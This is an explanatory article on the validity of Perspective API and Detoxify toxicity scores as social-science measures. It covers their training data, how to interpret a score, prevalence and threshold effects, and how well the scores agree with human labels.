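# Validity of Perspective API, Detoxify and similar toxicity scorers as measures in social-science research

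## What toxicity scorers are and how social scientists use them

A toxicity scorer is a ready-made program that gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that readers are more likely to find rude or abusive. News sites and online platforms use scorers to help moderate comments. Social scientists use the same programs, without retraining them, to measure incivility, hate speech and online harm in collections of posts too large for people to read. How far the resulting findings about parties, platforms and countries can be trusted depends on the validity of the scores, meaning how well they measure what the study is about.

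### Perspective API and Detoxify

Perspective API has been the standard scorer for most of a decade. Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for publishers who could not keep up with their comment sections, as Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains. Through the API (application programming interface), a user's program sends text to Google's servers and gets scores back. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make other people leave the conversation. Perspective also rates narrower attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. It is free and works in 18 languages.

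Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API. Laura Hanu and colleagues at Unitary, a content-moderation company, released it in 2020. Jigsaw had already run three public competitions to build better toxicity models, but Unitary's team found that nobody had released any of the trained entries. The team describes this in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. It trained three models of its own on the competition data and put them online. Unitary's model card, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists them as "original", "unbiased" and "multilingual", the last of which covers seven languages. Researchers can download the models and run them on an ordinary computer without going through a company's service.

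The comment "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" is invented, as are the scores below, which show only the form of the output.

| Attribute | Perspective | Detoxify ("unbiased") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Insult | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Profanity (Detoxify: "obscene") | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Identity attack | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0.00 |
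| Sexually explicit | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Perspective API and Detoxify return scores, so researchers have to decide whether a score such as 0.84 is high enough to count as toxic, or whether to use the raw number. The score can also depend on a single word. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a toxicity score of 99.70% for "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" and 0.05% for the same sentence without "stupid".

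### From posts to a finding

*Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2026) is a typical study. It compares how conservatives talk on Truth Social, the platform Donald Trump founded in 2021, with how they talk in the three largest conservative communities on Reddit.

One study started with about 600,000 posts from Truth Social and 687,000 from Reddit, all from February to October 2022, and used a language model to pick out the political ones. The researchers scored those posts with Perspective for toxicity and four other attributes, then averaged the scores for each platform. As a check, they set every score of 0.5 or below to zero and compared the platforms again. The relative differences held, so they reported the plain averages.

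The Reddit communities scored slightly higher for toxicity on average. In a further analysis of 4,000 posts from each source, the odds of a toxic post were 1.62 to 2.06 times as high in the three communities as on Truth Social. Wang and colleagues also found that the mean score in their main Truth Social dataset rose from about 0.03 to 0.20 during February and March 2022.

Two people hand-labelled 400 posts to test the filter for political content, and it was right about 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues report no such test of the toxicity scores. They acknowledge Perspective's known biases but argue that these do little harm here because they applied the same program to every platform, so "any systematic bias is shared across platforms". A lot of research with toxicity scorers relies on some version of that argument.

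### How widely researchers used Perspective, and its closure

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Fifty use it to measure online discourse, as Wang and colleagues did. Another 83 compare it with other classifiers, 61 use it to grade the output of large language models, 29 use it to filter those models' training text, and 18 criticise it.

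Fifty may well be an undercount, because half of the 768 records in the initial search came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and only 14 came from Web of Science, a general index of scholarly journals. The split between types of use is less certain than the total. One person sorted the papers, and when a language model was used as a cross-check, its labels for type of use matched that person's 80% of the time.

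Researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and accepted text without any preparation. Jigsaw also raised the usage limit for people who asked. The tool carried Google's name, grew out of work with Wikimedia and was used by the New York Times. Its popularity eventually became another reason to use it, since new studies with Perspective scores were easy to compare with older ones. Wang and colleagues say first that they chose it because it is widely used and well documented, which helps comparison with earlier work. Hartmann and colleagues think this is how Perspective became a standard without anyone having validated it as one. They argue for a replacement that researchers would own, and they concede that Perspective's failures look so numerous partly because Jigsaw published so much about it.

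Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun a Perspective score. Detoxify users will still have their model files, but they need to record which version they used, because Unitary warns that the versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from those in its own software library.

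### Constructs, instruments and human labels

Social scientists distinguish a concept, which is a broad and often contested notion such as incivility, from a construct, which is the explicitly defined version of it that a particular study sets out to measure. The instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a questionnaire, a team of coders or a toxicity scorer. Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support reading those numbers as a measure of the construct.

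Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, distinguish their construct from their instrument with unusual care. They study political incivility, defined as "hostile, disrespectful, or contemptuous political language", and exclude misinformation and hate speech as such. They used OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.1 to grade 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). They reserve the word "toxicity" for Perspective scores, which they use only to check some of their results. In their view, Perspective covers a broader construct that partly overlaps with incivility.

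*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) treats hate speech and toxicity as separate constructs and measures each with a different instrument in 110 million messages from Parler, a social network. It counts a message as hate speech if it contains any of 1,598 listed slurs and similar terms, and takes toxicity scores from Detoxify. One sample message, "Catch them and throw them all in prison", scored 0.51, while another, "Time to boycott Amazon", scored 0.10. The prison message is quite possibly uncivil, but whether it is hate speech depends on who "they" are, which cannot be determined from the text alone. The score is 0.51 in either case, so researchers need grounds other than the score to argue that it measures incivility or hate speech.

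Researchers usually test a toxicity scorer partly against human labels, which are judgements by raters or coders who apply the study's definition to a sample of texts. These labels are an imperfect reference because people disagree about what is rude.

### How to count a scorer's errors

Suppose coders label 1,000 comments and find 100 of them toxic. A researcher picks a threshold, and the scorer flags every comment whose score reaches it. The counts, again invented, look like this:

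| | Humans: toxic | Humans: not toxic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy come from those four inner cells and their totals.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | Share of all comments that humans call toxic | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
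| True-positive rate, or recall | Share of toxic comments that the scorer flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-toxic comments that the scorer flags | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged comments that humans call toxic | 80 / 170 | 47% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.890 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) | 0.53 |

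Kappa measures agreement after adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. The scorer and the coders agree on 890 comments out of 1,000, but a scorer that flagged nothing would agree with the coders on 900. If the scorer flagged 17% of comments at random and the coders called 10% toxic, the two would still agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4% of comments. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above it. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a scorer that flags nothing.

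Precision is poor in this example, although the false-positive rate is only 10%, because there are nine times as many harmless comments as toxic ones. Precision falls further as toxicity gets rarer. With the same two error rates in a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, only 14% of the flags would be correct.

Törnberg and Chueri had people code 1,195 tweets and compared the results with GPT-4.1's grades. For severe incivility, the model's precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.65, so roughly one flag in six was wrong and about a third of the severe tweets were missed. On the full four-point scale, the two main human coders agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.77, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. That figure is a rough guide to how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from a model.

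### Moderation and measurement

A scorer like this is useful in moderation, where a person reviews the comments it flags. In the example of 1,000 comments, a moderator who reads only the 170 flagged ones finds 80 of the 100 toxic comments with about a sixth of the work. The other 90 are false alarms, which the moderator can read and approve in a few minutes.

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, suggests using the API to help human moderators choose what to review. It advises against letting the API moderate on its own because "the models make too many errors". In 2017 a team at the New York Times reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the newspaper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that the Times tripled the number of articles open to comments with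 Perspective.

In moderation, the choice of threshold depends largely on staffing. Notes from Perspective's documentation, reproduced by ModsysML, suggest that a platform with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or more, while a publisher with a large team might spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7. The same notes advise social scientists who study harassment to experiment with 0.7 or 0.9, "similar to typical moderation use cases". There is no obvious reason why a threshold that suits moderators' workload should also separate harassment from other comments.

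In measurement, the score or the count of flags is the finding, and no one reviews the flagged comments to remove false positives. A researcher with the same 1,000 comments would report that 17% are toxic, when the coders say 10%. Scoring errors can also distort comparisons. Suppose 10% of comments on a second forum are also toxic, but people there swear less in jest, so the false-positive rate is 5% and the scorer flags 12.5% of comments. A researcher would report that the first forum is about a third more toxic than the second, although the whole difference would be scoring error.

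The argument about shared bias therefore needs evidence, because scoring every post with the same program doesn't guarantee the same error rates across platforms. Wang and colleagues describe Truth Social as a place for broadcasting and Reddit as a place for argument, which is a reason to suspect that Perspective makes different mistakes on the two. Their result may well be right, but checking it would require human labels from both platforms.

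Scoring errors matter more when the difference between groups is small. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, scored 261,501 posts and 2.4 million replies from X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Republican-leaning posts had a median toxicity of 0.144 and Democratic-leaning posts 0.129. With so many posts, the difference is highly statistically significant, but a random Republican-leaning post scores higher than a random Democratic-leaning one only about 50.7% of the time. No moderator would treat a comment at 0.144 differently from one at 0.129. An error of 0.02 that affected only one party's posts would be enough to reverse the order.

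Singh and colleagues' comparison of replies is more robust. Under Republican posts, replies from Democrats had a median score of 0.263 and replies from fellow Republicans 0.164. That gap is more than six times as wide, so a scoring error that affected one party more than the other would have to be correspondingly large to produce it. Singh and colleagues had coders check the party labels on 384 posts and 384 replies, but they report no human check of the toxicity scores, so the size of any such error is unknown.

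## How a comment becomes a score, and what the number means

Perspective and Detoxify scores predict how paid raters would judge a comment. The meaning of a 0.7 score therefore depends on which comments the raters read, what question they answered and how Jigsaw turned their answers into numbers.

### The comments

Perspective grew out of a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million comments from the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and write to one another. They used the pages' edit history because editors tend to delete attacks quickly, and the current pages would not include them.

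In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9%. A classifier needs many examples of what it is meant to detect, so Wulczyn and colleagues added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. The rate among these comments was 16.9%. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set, about 13 times the rate in ordinary talk-page discussion.

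*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and public code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built Perspective's models. Jigsaw trained the toxicity model on a proprietary collection that included Wikipedia comments. The New York Times also shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, which Jigsaw used for a separate set of attributes, such as "inflammatory", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". The labels for these attributes were tags that the newspaper's moderators had attached in the course of their work. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments had been tagged "inflammatory", and that the moderators would probably have used finer tags if they had known what the tags would be for. A researcher who uses one of these attributes is measuring comments against one newspaper's moderation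 standards, which may be fine for news comments but is a strange choice for most other text.

According to the documentation that ModsysML reproduces, Jigsaw machine-translated English comments that already had labels for use in languages with little forum data. The label on a translated comment is therefore a judgement of the English original.

### The question

Wulczyn and colleagues recruited raters through Crowdflower, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters could mark whether an attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, or only quoted. The team had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among raters. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it doesn't show that the raters and Wikipedia's editors mean the same thing by a personal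 attack. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge this and say they knew little about their 4,053 raters.

At least ten people judged each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can handle many raters. Other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour had found similar levels of agreement. Raters were unanimous on a minority of comments.

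For toxicity, Jigsaw asked raters to place each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", then mark which narrower attributes, such as insult or threat, it had. The raters' instructions differed slightly from Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity.

Under the public definition, a toxic comment has to be both rude and likely to make people leave. The instructions to raters joined the two parts with "or", so a comment also qualified if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters could therefore apply the label on either ground alone. For example, answering a friend's football prediction with "you absolute muppet" is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave, so it isn't toxic by the public definition, but a rater who followed the instructions could well have called it toxic. A polite, graphic account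 of an injury could also count under the instructions, because it might drive readers away without being rude.

Raters also had to guess whether a comment would make people leave, since nobody checked whether anyone did. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic content was removed from their feeds, so toxicity apparently keeps some readers around. Researchers who want to show that toxicity drives people out of a conversation need data on who left, because a toxicity score doesn't measure that.

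### From votes to training targets

Suppose seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic. A model can be trained to predict either 1, because the majority called it toxic, or 0.7, the fraction who did, and this choice changes what its scores mean.

During training, the model's predictions incur a penalty called cross-entropy. For a prediction *p* and a target *y*, the penalty is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

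which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. If the model cannot tell a group of comments apart, the best available prediction for all of them is their average target. So a model that learns from fractions produces an estimate of the share of raters who would object. A model that learns from majorities produces an estimate of the probability that most raters would object. Take a kind of comment that reliably splits raters seven to three. It should score about 0.7 on the first model and close to 1 on the second.

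Wulczyn and colleagues trained some models on the fraction of raters who saw an attack and others on the majority vote, and the fractions worked better. Their best model had an AUC of 0.966 with fractions and 0.959 with majority votes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the fraction of raters who saw an attack was 0.68 with fractions and 0.59 with majority votes. Fractions even helped to predict the majority vote, presumably because majority labels treat a comment that offends everyone the same as one that offends six people in ten.

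Perspective's documentation also describes training targets as fractions. Three to ten raters tag each comment, and if six out of ten tag it as toxic, the target is 0.6. These targets are noisy. Three raters can only produce targets of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 70% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, a random sample of ten raters will include five to nine who call it toxic about 92% of the time. Training on millions of comments averages out much of this noise.

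The score can't show how toxic raters found a comment, because converting their ratings on a four-point scale into the fraction who found it toxic discards the degree. If nine out of ten raters find one comment slightly rude and the same nine find another vile, both comments get a training target of 0.9.

### The model

Wulczyn and colleagues' best model counted short runs of characters, which helped it recognize creatively spelled swearwords, but it almost entirely ignored word order. By 2021, according to Rieder and Skop, Perspective represented each word as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and fed these lists to a neural network.

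*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, which reads text as bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It therefore needs no fixed vocabulary and can process odd spellings and emojis. The first component groups neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four, weights the possible groupings and halves the length of the sequence. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, turns the shortened sequence into a single list of numbers. The last layer converts that list into a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

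The model first learned to fill in missing stretches of text, using ordinary web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then learned to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled records, most of them English. Jigsaw drew these records from text that Perspective's users had submitted for scoring. The API stored submissions unless the user set a flag to prevent it, so social scientists who scored posts without the flag may have supplied some of the training data.

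Researchers often cite the paper by Lees and colleagues to describe the scorer they used, but that description is reliable only for some languages and dates. Jigsaw launched the paper's model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. English and the other existing languages stayed on older models, although Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the new one later. Jigsaw published no full record of model changes, so it is hard to tell which model produced an English score from 2022 or 2023.

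On a test set from Perspective's own traffic, the new model had an AUC of 0.977 for English and the old one 0.974. Both were excellent at scoring comments that raters had labelled toxic above those labelled harmless. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If Jigsaw had halved every score, the AUC would have stayed the same, so these figures are no evidence that a score of 0.7 corresponds to any 70% probability or proportion.

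### Detoxify's three versions

Each version learned from a different competition's data.

| Version | Jigsaw competition | Source of the comments | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | Toxic Comment Classification | Wikipedia talk pages | English |
| unbiased | Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification | News sites that used the Civil Comments platform | English |
| multilingual | Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification | Both of the above | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish |

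The name "unbiased" describes the aim of the second competition, not a test result. Soon after Perspective's launch, researchers and activists noticed that words such as "gay" and "black" raised a comment's score. Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to its training data as non-toxic examples. It then ran the competition to find better remedies. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw later released the individual raters' judgements for the Civil Comments data. Researchers can therefore examine who disagreed with whom instead of relying on the fractions.

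In the multilingual competition, the organisers supplied training comments only in English, and entrants commonly added machine translations. When a model trained this way scores a Turkish comment, the score depends heavily on how English-speaking raters judged English comments.

Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify takes its construct of toxicity, as well as its data, from Jigsaw. A common robustness check is to score the same posts with Perspective and Detoxify and report that the results agree. Agreement rules out some quirks of a particular model, but it is little evidence that the raters' idea of toxicity suits the study, because both scorers learned that idea from labels that Jigsaw collected.

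### What the score leaves out

Perspective scores a comment without the conversation around it. The API has a field for context, such as the article or comment being replied to, but according to the documentation this feature is "coming soon" and filling in the field doesn't change the score. Rieder and Skop found that raters had also judged the comments without context. "Well, you would say that" therefore gets the same score under a death notice as under a joke, and the score predicts how a reader who had seen neither would react.

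Wulczyn and colleagues used only the text of each comment so that anyone could test the model by typing in sentences, and so that it would also work outside Wikipedia. Both are useful in a general-purpose tool, but a model that uses only the text makes errors on comments whose meaning depends on the exchange around them.

Perspective also ignores the end of a long text. Talas and Hutchings, in *Hacker's Paradise*, used it to score song lyrics from a hacking forum. They found that the API accepted requests of up to 20 kilobytes but processed only the first 501 characters, and they reported this to Google as a bug. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the published documentation doesn't mention the limit. The lyrics posts averaged about 184 words, so much of a typical post probably had no effect on its score.

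Truncation does not affect a 280-character tweet. It could matter a lot for Reddit posts, parliamentary speeches or comparisons between platforms where people write at different lengths, because the score for a long text is based only on its opening. A text that is courteous for two paragraphs and abusive in the third gets a low toxicity score.

The limit is close to the 512 bytes that Lees and colleagues set as their model's maximum input in training, which may explain it. If so, text is cut off after fewer characters in some languages, since a Russian letter takes two bytes and most Chinese characters take three. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring long texts in pieces, but they then have to choose between the average score and the highest, and a long speech with a single insult will score very differently under the two rules. Detoxify also has a limit, but a higher one, because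 the models it builds on take up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is usually several hundred words.

### Three readings of 0.7

The most popular reading of a score of 0.7 is that seven out of ten readers would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw encouraged this reading. An archived version of its home page describes the score as "the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic", and its documentation explains 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. This fits how Jigsaw made the training targets, provided that "people" means the kind of people who do paid rating tasks.

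There is some evidence that scores track the share of people who see a comment as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues had 20 raters label each of 8,000 comments, then tested how well different predictors matched the share of ten raters who saw an attack. The average vote of the other ten had a rank correlation of 0.71 with that share, compared with 0.66 for the model's scores. This early model's scores therefore followed the division of opinion nearly as well as a second panel did. Hartmann and colleagues state that Perspective scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, which is too strong if it means that the two are unrelated, but fair if it means that a score of 0.7 shouldn't be read as exactly 70%. A rank correlation, like an AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, not their level.

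The second reading treats the score as the model's confidence. The documentation that refers to nine out of ten people also describes comments between 0.3 and 0.7 as ones "about which the model is uncertain", which is a different claim. A crude political joke might score 0.5 because half of all readers dislike it, and the training data includes thousands of similar jokes. A sentence in unfamiliar slang might score 0.5 because the training data gives almost no indication of whether everyone or nobody would object. The average expected vote is one half in both cases, so a researcher can't tell them apart by their scores. A researcher who treats middling scores as a measure of controversy will count the slang as controversial.

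The third reading is severity, so that a comment scoring 0.9 is worse than one scoring 0.7. Rieder and Skop reject this reading, and the fact that the targets don't preserve the four-point scale supports them. Severe abuse tends to get more votes than mild rudeness, so severity and score often rise together. But "you are an idiot" can get a very high score because nearly everyone agrees that it's rude, while a veiled threat that half the readers miss will score much lower. Researchers adopt the severity reading when they compare average scores and conclude that one party's posts are "more toxic" than another's. On the first reading, a higher average strictly means that raters would object to the posts more often.

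### The same score where toxicity is rare

Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's release notes from 2017, report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. This complicates every interpretation of the scores, because few real collections have that balance. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about nine out of ten people, because rescaling scores to fit a balanced dataset generally moves them away from the raters' vote shares.

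If the normalisation worked perfectly, 70% of the texts scoring 0.70 in the balanced dataset were toxic. The odds that such a text is toxic are then 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Because the dataset contained equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, this means toxic texts are 2.33 times as likely as non-toxic ones to score 0.70.

Now take a collection in which 7.6% of comments are toxic. Before anyone looks at a score, the odds that a comment is toxic are 0.076/0.924, or about 0.08 to 1. The score contributes the same evidence as before, so the new odds are

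(0.7/0.3) × (0.076/0.924) = 0.19,

which is a probability of 0.19/1.19, or about 0.16. The comment that was 70% likely to be toxic in the balanced dataset is 16% likely to be toxic here. The table gives the probability for other scores, and for a collection as mild as Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample.

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 7.6% toxic | 0.9% toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
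| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Under these assumptions, a comment's score must exceed 1 minus the prevalence for the comment to be more likely toxic than non-toxic. That threshold is 0.924 in the middle collection and 0.991 in the mild one.

Average scores are also distorted. If a scorer is calibrated on a dataset that is half toxic, its scores there average 0.5, so the average for toxic texts and the average for non-toxic texts must add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.2. When 7.6% of comments are toxic, the overall average is 0.076 × 0.8 + 0.924 × 0.2 = 0.25, more than three times the true share. If the toxic share then doubles to 15.2%, the average rises only to 0.29, an increase of less than a fifth.

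The calculation rests on two assumptions, neither of them safe. The first is that the scores were calibrated on the balanced dataset. The second is that the new collection differs from that dataset only in prevalence, so that toxic comments have the same spread of scores in both places, and so do non-toxic ones. The release notes are four years older than the first of the new models, and Lees and colleagues do not mention normalisation in their account of launching it.

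Wang and colleagues' average of about 0.03 for Truth Social's first weeks is another reason for doubt. If both assumptions held, non-toxic posts would have to average 0.03 or less and toxic ones 0.97 or more, which is an implausibly clean separation. Either Jigsaw was no longer normalising scores in this way when Wang and colleagues used the API, or those first posts were blander than the non-toxic half of Jigsaw's dataset. The 16% figure therefore illustrates how much the meaning of a score can change, but researchers can't use it to correct their own data.

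To choose a threshold for estimating how common attacks are, researchers need human labels from the collection they are studying. Wulczyn and colleagues did this for Wikipedia. Using randomly sampled comments, without the extra ones from blocked users, they found that false positives and missed attacks were equal in number at a threshold of 0.425, so the model flagged the same share of comments as the raters did. They then checked the match on fresh comments, both overall and separately by year and by whether the author had logged in. More than a third of the flags at that threshold were wrong, but the estimated rate of attacks in the fresh comments was within the margin of error of the raters' rate.

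## How closely scores agree with human raters

On Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues' early model matched raters' judgments nearly as well as a second panel of raters did. In tests on other text, Perspective's results have ranged from a weak correlation with human ratings to 92% accuracy. Much of that variation comes from which texts the researchers chose and what they counted as toxic.

The date of a test also matters because users could not choose a version of Perspective's model. *Whispering Experts* (2024) points out that the model could therefore change even during a study. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes the model then in use as a convolutional neural network, an older design than the Transformer of December 2021. Results published up to 2021 therefore concern older models, and some later results on English text may too.

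### Correlation with graded ratings

For the largest test, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 American raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, which were posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020.

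The correlation between the ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. That is weak, but the sample made a high correlation difficult to reach. A pilot had shown that raters disagreed most about comments with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, so the team took half of its sample from that range. A correlation shrinks when a sample has few clear cases at either end, so 0.39 is not an estimate of the correlation in a random sample of tweets.

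The results for separate bands of scores are more useful, because oversampling does little harm when every comment in a band has a similar score. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least three of its five raters found it "moderately toxic" or worse. Their accuracy figures imply these shares:

| Perspective score | Share of comments that raters found toxic |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% |
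| 0.2–0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 51% |

The share of toxic comments rises with each score band, so the scores are informative. But only about half of the comments scoring above 0.9 were toxic by this standard, although such a score suggests that nine in ten readers would object. Part of the gap arises because the table counts "slightly toxic" comments as harmless, and counting them as toxic would raise the shares. Kumar and colleagues advise against using off-the-shelf scorers to measure how common online abuse is without further calibration.

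### Accuracy against yes/no labels

Most researchers who check Perspective ask people to label text as "toxic" or "not toxic" and count how often the scorer agrees. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) did this more carefully than most in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*. They took 3,000 random tweets from conversations that involved five American news outlets in 2018. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each tweet using Perspective's own definition of toxicity, and the researchers used the majority label. They chose a score threshold using 600 of the tweets and tested it on the other 2,400.

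Perspective classified 82% of the tweets correctly, with an F1 of 0.63. If false positives and misses were about equally common, these figures imply that roughly 24% of the tweets were toxic. Labeling every tweet harmless would then have been right about 76% of the time, only six points less. The AUC was 0.86, compared with the 0.97 that *RealToxicityPrompts* reports for Perspective's model in 2020, which means that a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored below a randomly chosen harmless one 14% of the time instead of 3%. Some of that drop could come from the labels, since a panel of three crowd workers produces noisy ratings.

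Studies that use toxicity scores to answer a social-science question usually check them on much smaller samples. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, tested the scores used in their study of TikTok videos about the 2024 US election. Two coders labelled the transcripts of 100 random videos and resolved disagreements by discussion. Perspective's scores matched the final labels for 92 of the videos.

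A different 100 videos would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval suited to small samples (the Wilson interval) runs from 85% to 96%. The scorer's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 15%. Recall is less certain still, because only the toxic texts count towards it:

| Estimate | Count | 95% interval |
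| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of 92% | 92 of 100 texts | 85% to 96% |
| Recall of 92%, if 50 of the 100 texts are toxic | 46 of 50 | 81% to 97% |
| Recall of 80%, if 10 of the 100 texts are toxic | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |

Estimating an accuracy of 92% to within two percentage points either way would take about 700 texts, and comparing accuracy between groups would take more. If the 100 texts were 50 from each party and accuracy was about 92% for both, the margin of error on the difference would be 11 points either way. A check of this size can detect a scorer that fails badly, but it can't rule out uneven error that would distort a comparison between parties.

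Biswas and colleagues also had to turn scores into yes/no answers, so they counted a video as toxic if its score was above the median for their dataset. This rule labels half of all videos toxic, whatever their content. The coders agreed with it 92% of the time, so they must have found roughly half the videos toxic too. High precision is easiest to achieve when toxicity is this common. The study used the continuous scores, but the check doesn't show whether a transcript scored 0.6 is more toxic than one scored 0.4 when both fall on the same side of the median.

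A larger check can be just as hard to interpret if the researchers choose the texts by score. Shafin and Ahmed (2025), in *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations*, used Perspective to score 56 million posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to state influence campaigns. They flagged a post as toxic if any of six attributes scored above 0.5, and 1.53% of posts met that threshold. Two people with content moderation experience then labelled 500 English posts, half flagged and half not. The first agreed with Perspective on 89.7% of posts (a kappa of 0.79) and the second on 92.8% (0.85). They agreed with each other on 90.4% (0.81).

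Perspective apparently did as well as a human coder. But the full collection has 64 unflagged posts for every flagged one, so mistakes on unflagged posts matter far more there than in the sample. The second coder disagreed with Perspective on 36 posts, and Shafin and Ahmed don't report how many of those were flagged. If all 36 were false positives, 86% of the flags were right and Perspective missed nothing in the sample. If 18 were false positives and 18 were misses, 7.2% of the unflagged posts were toxic. In that case, assuming the English posts are typical, about 8.5% of the whole collection would be toxic, not the 1.5% that Perspective flagged, and Perspective would have found only a sixth of the toxic posts.

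In that second case, kappa for the whole collection would be about 0.26, although agreement would still be 93%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists this as a known paradox in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much rarer than the other. A kappa from a balanced sample is a poor guide to how well a scorer works on the unbalanced collection the sample came from. Reporting the four cells of the table for the 500 posts and the share of the collection that was flagged would have let readers estimate agreement and kappa for the whole collection.

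### Tests of Detoxify

There is much less evidence about Detoxify. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) compared it with human labels on 100 random texts from each of three datasets: the Civil Comments data from Jigsaw's second competition and two collections of hateful or offensive posts.

| Dataset | Detoxify "original" | Detoxify "unbiased" | Perspective | One label for every text |
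| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | 92% | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| HateXplain | 61% | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 56% | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The last column shows the result of giving every text the more common label. On Civil Comments, Detoxify's "unbiased" version labeled six more texts per 100 correctly than this baseline, but Unitary had trained it on the same dataset. On the other two datasets, neither Detoxify nor Perspective did meaningfully better than the baseline.

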